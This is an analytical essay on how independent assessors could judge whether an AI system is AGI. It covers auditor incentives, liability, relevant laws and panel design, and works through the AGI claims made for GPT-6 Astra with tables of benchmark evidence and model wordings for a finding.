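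Rotating auditors has had mixed results. A new auditor has less reason to defend old decisions, but knows less about the client and may miss more in the first years. The European Union generally requires large companies to change their audit firm after ten years, while the United States requires only a change of partner. Replacing a whole AGI assessment team would lose a lot of experience, which matters because elicitation takes practice. It makes more sense to replace the lead and some of the panel, keep the engineers, and occasionally bring in a second team to repeat part of the work.

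The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that barred the American board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to report weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and to warn that a client might not survive. Inspectors also need oversight. Former board employees who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, which gave the firm a chance to improve them beforehand. An AI developer could gain a similar advantage by hiring someone who remembers an assessor's held-out test.

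Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but it can also destroy an audit firm. After prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice, its clients left and the firm collapsed, putting tens of thousands of people out of work. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. AI has so few qualified assessors that losing even one would hurt. These reforms also didn't end large frauds. In 2020, the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years.

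Assessors should be liable for misconduct that a court can check, such as hiding a conflict of interest, inventing a result or secretly changing the decision rule, but not for the verdict itself. A court cannot prove an AGI verdict wrong the way it can check a company's accounts against its bank balance. Assessors who could be sued over their verdicts would also be tempted to answer "not established" every time. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them. Requiring the lead assessor to sign an AGI assessment would cost almost nothing.

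### What the law provides

Several laws and policies now give outside evaluators a role, but they concern safety.

In Europe, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. Developers that sign the Act's code of practice agree to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against outsiders who test their models and publish the findings responsibly. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), speakers called for legal protection for evaluators, and the researcher Deb Raji said that AI auditors had no protection against retaliation.

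American federal policy is mostly voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 led to talks with AI companies about voluntary standards for releasing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The September accord and its December deadlines are also voluntary.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, while the European code fully covers both.

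Several stronger bills are before Congress, but none has become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the three main proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

None of these measures appears to require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. Two others come close. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 set up a Pentagon committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including toward AGI. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and help Congress judge whether they could reach superintelligence. Both provide for officials to assess how AI might develop, without requiring outsiders to decide whether an existing system is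 AGI.

An AGI assessor therefore has no legal right to access and must get any protection from the contract. The European promise against retaliation is a good clause to copy. It could also last for several years after publication and cover the assessor's individual staff, who may want to work with the developer again.

### When either verdict can pay

A safety auditor usually knows which answer the developer wants. An AGI assessor may not, because a developer can profit from either one.

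A positive verdict could help a company raise money, recruit researchers and win customers. Under the Microsoft–OpenAI clause, it would also have ended large payments. Hassabis expects even the label "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige". But a company found to have built AGI might face a licensing system, stricter security rules or an order like the one that froze Anthropic's models. A contract might also reduce its control over its technology once AGI arrives. The same company could therefore want a positive verdict while it is raising money and a negative one months later, when a legislature is debating new rules.

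Safeguards against a developer that wants its system judged to be AGI do little against one that wants the opposite verdict. In the first case, the assessor should watch for leaked questions, a specially prepared version of the system and unrealistic spending on each answer. In the second, the developer may hide its best model or give poor advice on how to elicit the system's abilities. Before testing, the assessor should ask the developer to list in writing every contract, investment, staff bonus and law that would change with the verdict, and should publish as much of the list as confidentiality allows. If the developer has some financial reasons to want each verdict, the assessor needs both sets of safeguards.

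Other people can also have reasons to prefer a particular verdict. The companies that pay into a pooled fund are rivals, and most of them would lose if one were declared the first to build AGI. A government may want its own country's company to win, or may want to avoid alarming voters. Assessors might become famous by declaring that a system is AGI, but they could get another contract next year if they find that it isn't AGI yet. A commissioner can remove this incentive to delay by agreeing in advance on the number of assessments and the fee for each, whatever the verdicts.

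Two companies with opposite interests can balance a panel by each appointing some of its members, as in commercial arbitration. For a panel of seven, each company could name two members, and those four would choose the other three. If a verdict needs five votes, neither company's appointees can carry one against the other's without all three neutral members, and neither pair can block one alone. The companies would split the fee equally and pay it to a third party before testing starts, so that neither could stop paying once it saw how the results were going.

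## Writing the finding: the AGI claims made for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had suggested that AGI had arrived. Nobody had commissioned an external assessment of that claim, but OpenAI and outside testers have published enough results to show what an assessor could fairly write about it.

### What Brockman and Huang said

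At the launch briefing, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

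Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the system to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous model, Astra or the next one.

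An assessor can't test whether an era has begun. The nearest testable claim is that Astra has crossed most people's threshold for AGI. A survey could at least find out what that threshold is, but Brockman didn't cite one. He did mention a US government review of Astra, but that review is voluntary and doesn't clear models for release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

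Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," crediting Astra and promising 400,000 more of Nvidia's AI chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

Huang had also said in March that AGI had been achieved. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). This is a poor definition of general intelligence, but it can be checked. The September post gave no definition that could be checked. TechSpot (2026) thought both statements sounded like attempts to sell chips. Huang's opinion isn't independent evidence because he has a commercial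 interest, though that doesn't make him wrong.

### How others responded

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability. He predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would show that Astra isn't AGI only if the definition requires every human ability rather than most of them.

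Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe that Astra is AGI. Her reason is that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. That supports a verdict of "not established" better than "no", since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on launch day, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote that Astra looked like a genuine advance. But he didn't regard success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI, and he expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access but sceptics had not, which is a fair objection to any evaluation whose testers are chosen by the developer.

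By October, outside researchers were warning that Astra's record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is a weak objection to the ARC-AGI-3 result, because OpenAI's memory settings contain no strategy for the games. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also discloses an added instruction for one coding benchmark, which told Astra to follow each project's conventions and avoid needless test files. OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its Codex product and that nobody tuned it for the benchmark.

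The consultancy Forrester took the opposite side in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its claim is much better than Huang's because it had published its criteria in August 2025, so people who disagree can see what they are disputing. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. For the first of its four stages, however, a system need only work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Many people would say that a system limited to one domain isn't general.

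Forrester's evidence is weaker than its definition. Forrester itself says that Astra only just passes on learning and collaborates unreliably. It also cites Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 alongside code libraries that Astra wrote while playing, but the score and the libraries come from separate tests with different harnesses.

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. This table follows the society's comparison, except for the last row, which comes from OpenAI's launch results.

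| Evidence | Tests |
|---|---|
| Astra, tested by outsiders | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Astra, reported by OpenAI | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6%; OSWorld 2.0: 72.6%; Agents' Last Exam: 59.3%; Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9%; Humanity's Last Exam, with tools: 57.2%; AutomationBench: 41.4% |
| Earlier GPT models only | Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace Test |
| No result among those OpenAI published at launch | The Coffee Test, the Robot Student Test and the Employment Test, among others |

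The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. That was a demanding standard for hand-written programs, but the designers of a neural network can rarely explain a particular output that way. In the Coffee Test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, so it needs a body. The Employment Test asks whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid to do.

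The AGI Society is right to label results from earlier models, because a new model isn't necessarily better at everything. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). An assessor who called Astra AGI because of its broad performance would probably have to say the same of Sol and Fable 5.1. The case for singling out Astra rests mainly on its ability to learn unfamiliar games.

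### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet in December 2024. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* says that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide.

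| Task | Closest evidence for Astra at launch | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | None published by OpenAI | Any test |
| Understand a new novel | Found 96% to 100% of items hidden in very long texts | Questions about plot and motives |
| Write obituaries without inventing facts | Misstates its own abilities a third as often as Sol | Checks of facts about other people |
| Master almost any new video game | ARC-AGI-3 | Larger and faster games |
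| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise from Harvey, a legal AI company | A count of invented cases |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 53.3% on FrontierCode, which has shorter tasks | Programs of that length |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | None published by OpenAI | Any test |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | None published by OpenAI | Any test |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | Helped prove a stronger result on gaps between primes | A paradigm shift made with little human help |
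| Convert proofs into a form computers can check | Converted a proof about fluid flow | 20 successes on 20 papers |

On launch day, Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the tasks. He later credited Astra with one or two, according to *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, an unsigned summary that is weak evidence by itself. The most likely candidates are the video games and the proofs.

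The eight-of-ten rule is stricter than it looks. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as suitable for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most proficient people alive. A system that did everything in the first two groups would need two more successes, including at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality. Hardly any human could pass, so success would be impressive evidence, but failure is little evidence about whether a system matches an ordinary adult.

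The rule also doesn't require repeated success, as a commenter on Marcus and Brundage's page pointed out. A system that writes a clean legal brief 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one clean brief in ten attempts. Only the proof task has a clear standard of reliability, and that standard is strict. A system that converts 97% of papers correctly would fail the 20-paper test nearly half the time.

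### Crediting Astra with another system's work

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous mathematical problem about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI credits the proof to an internal model more capable than Astra, though people might cite it as evidence that Astra is AGI. According to the AGI Society, Astra put the proof into a form that a computer can check, and verified it.

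That is evidence about Astra's ability to convert proofs, not to discover them. The discovery would count in an assessment of OpenAI's best system, but the assessor would then need access to the internal model and couldn't substitute Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score for that model's missing results.

The mistake of combining different systems' results matters most when a rule counts successes. Suppose one model can do seven of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks and another can do five, including one that the first can't. Together they reach the eight needed to pass, but neither does alone. The bet rules out ten completely separate systems but doesn't say how many are allowed, so the judges would have to decide whether two count as one. An assessor can avoid the problem by recording each system's results in a separate column and never adding across columns.

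A version of the same error is possible even with tables for one model, because no single configuration necessarily achieved every score in Astra's launch tables. OpenAI reports the best score that Astra achieved at any effort level on each test. Its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, came at less than maximum effort. OpenAI also says that results from its research environment may differ slightly from those of the ChatGPT product.

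### The finding under three definitions

These findings use evidence published by early December 2026. "High" confidence means the assessor expects at least nine in ten such findings to hold up, and "moderate" means at least two in three.

| | OpenAI's charter | Well-educated adult | Learning as efficiently as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding** | Not met | Not established | Met for small, unfamiliar games; not established for learning in general |
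| **Scope** | All paid work, judged mainly from freelance computer projects | Ten mental abilities | Private ARC-AGI-3 games |
| **Test conditions** | Remote Labor Index; score published by Anthropic, a competitor | Mostly OpenAI's own tests, at the best effort level for each | OpenAI's memory features; one run at each effort level |
| **Missing evidence** | Physical work, teamwork and whole jobs | Scores on all ten abilities, especially long-term memory | Longer, open-ended tasks; what the training data contained |
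| **Confidence** | Moderate | High that the evidence is insufficient | High for the games |

**The charter.** Astra matched or outperformed the professional on 20.8% of the index's 240 projects, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 26%. To outperform people at most paid work, Astra would have to do far better on untested work, some of which is physical. Confidence is only moderate because a better harness might raise the score.

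**The well-educated adult.** OpenAI's launch results for Astra don't include a score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. OpenAI describes a feature that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, but Hendrycks and colleagues would probably regard this as a workaround for a lack of long-term memory. If Astra scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, that alone would mean it falls short of the well-educated adult standard.

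Of the three bodies of evidence, the one on learning efficiency is the strongest, because ARC Prize ran the test itself on private games. But the test covers only a small part of what people learn.

Nobody set a decision rule before these results came out, which weakens all three findings. An assessor working from public evidence should say so prominently.

### An overstated version and an empty one

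Many people will read only one paragraph of the report, so the assessor should write that paragraph with particular care. This one would be fair:

> With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra learns small, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need. Its work is as good as a professional's on about one in five freelance computer projects, so it probably doesn't meet the standard in OpenAI's charter. No public result shows whether it matches a well-educated adult in every mental ability. The evidence doesn't establish that Astra is AGI under any of these three definitions.

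An overstated version might be:

> Independent tests confirm that GPT-6 Astra has reached AGI. It scored 99.9% on a test of general intelligence and solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

The score is real, but the paragraph leaves out the harness and treats one benchmark as a definition. It also credits Astra with the other model's proof. A sceptic could just as easily overstate the opposite case by writing that Astra "fails four out of five jobs", when the index tests projects rather than jobs.

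An empty version is harder to spot because everything in it is true:

> GPT-6 Astra shows remarkable progress in several areas, but important limitations remain. Whether it counts as AGI depends on the definition.

Somebody could have written the same about GPT-4 in 2023. No test result could have contradicted it, and it gives an investor or a minister nothing to act on. An assessor can check whether a paragraph is too vague by replacing the system's name with that of a much weaker system. If the paragraph is still true, it needs more detail.

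### What the report must contain

| Item | What to include | In Astra's case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The exact wording and anything the assessor added | Whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work |
| Decision rule | The rule, its date and any later changes | No rule existed before the results |
| System version | Model, effort, harness, tools and dates of testing | GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra |
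| Untested abilities | A list beside the verdict, not in an appendix | Remembering for weeks, hearing, working in a team |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and whether about the evidence or the definition | Forrester would accept a much lower standard |
| Conflicts of interest | Money, and public positions that a verdict would vindicate or embarrass | Nvidia supplies the chips; Marcus and Brundage have a bet |
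| Developer's response | The developer's objections, with the assessor's replies | OpenAI's case for its own harness |
| Expiry date | When readers should stop relying on the finding | Six months after testing, or earlier if a condition for retesting applies |
| Conditions for retesting | Events that reopen the question | A new version, a better harness or a leaked test |

A conflict of interest need not involve profit. Marcus and Brundage have both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins their bet, but each has publicly predicted how it will turn out. A panel that included one of them should probably include the other.

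A finding needs an expiry date because readers apply old findings to new systems. Live Science reported that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of the year. Someone who read in December that "Astra" had failed an assessment in September might easily have applied the result to the wrong model.

Negative findings also go out of date faster than positive ones. If a fixed version of a system has demonstrated an ability in a sound test, later discoveries about how to use the system won't invalidate that finding. But a better harness can reveal an ability that the first assessor missed, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. The assessor should retest a system judged "not AGI" or "not established" whenever a generally available harness substantially improves its results, even if the developer hasn't changed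 the model.
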